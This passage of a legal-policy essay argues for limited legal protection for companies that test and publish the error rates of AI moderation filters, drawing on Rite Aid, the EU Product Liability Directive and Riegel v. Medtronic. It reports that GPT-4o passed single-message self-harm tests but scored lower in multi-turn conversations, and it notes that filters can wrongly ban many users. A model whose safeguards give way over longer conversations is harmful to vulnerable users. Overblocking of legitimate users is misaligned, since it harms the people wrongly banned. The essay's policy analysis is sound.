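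Lawyers might object that measuring errors creates evidence for plaintiffs, who could use a finding such as a 10% miss rate in court. The worry is reasonable. In an invented example, an untested filter's misses injure ten people, and two of them win in court because the rest can't prove fault. Testing lets the company fix some faults, so only six people are injured, but the test records help 40% of them win. The company now pays an average of 2.4 awards instead of two, even though four fewer people are injured.

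Legal protection for test results could correct this. In the example, testing becomes the cheaper choice once fewer than a third of the injured people win their cases. Limiting what the results can prove would be better than keeping them secret, because users and regulators need them too. American courts already do something similar with repairs. A plaintiff can't use a company's repair of a product after an accident to prove negligence, but can use it for some other purposes. A court could likewise hold that a published error rate doesn't prove negligence by itself, while letting the plaintiff show that the company knew of a specific fault and didn't fix it.

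Companies increasingly face legal risk if they don't test their filters. The FTC's case against Rite Aid rested partly on the company's failure to test its facial recognition system. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a product is presumed defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

The more serious objection is that a fixed standard can protect the provider of a weak filter. According to the complaint in Raine's case, GPT-4o, the model he used, got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers gave it one message at a time, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. These tests measured the model's answers, not the separate moderation filter. If the law had protected any model that passed the single-message test, OpenAI would have had a defence even though the test left out longer conversations like those Raine had before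 he died. The British accreditation standard would also be a poor basis for protection, because it sets no maximum false positive rate.

American medical device law suggests how to limit the problem. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a device that has been through the FDA's full approval process, which took about 1,200 hours of review per application. In 1996, the Court had refused the same protection to a device cleared by a quicker route, which took about 20 hours and in which the FDA mainly checked whether the device resembled an older one. Protection depended on how closely the FDA had examined the device's safety. Even full approval is an imperfect guide, since a patient injured by an approved but badly designed device may get no compensation.

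Complete immunity would be a mistake for filters that change every month. If outsiders have tested the current version for the action in question, it seems about right to presume that the company took reasonable care. A plaintiff could rebut that presumption by showing that the test left out the relevant kind of use, or that staff ignored a specific warning. Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't rely on a single-message test against Raine's parents, and a low miss rate wouldn't excuse it for ignoring a victim's report.

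The protection should also depend on how the company treats people it wrongly bans. If it depends only on missed harm, a company could earn it with a filter that misses very little because it bans far too many people. A company that wants protection from claims by victims' families should also have to meet a limit on wrongful bans, and give up the $240 cap when it exceeds that limit.
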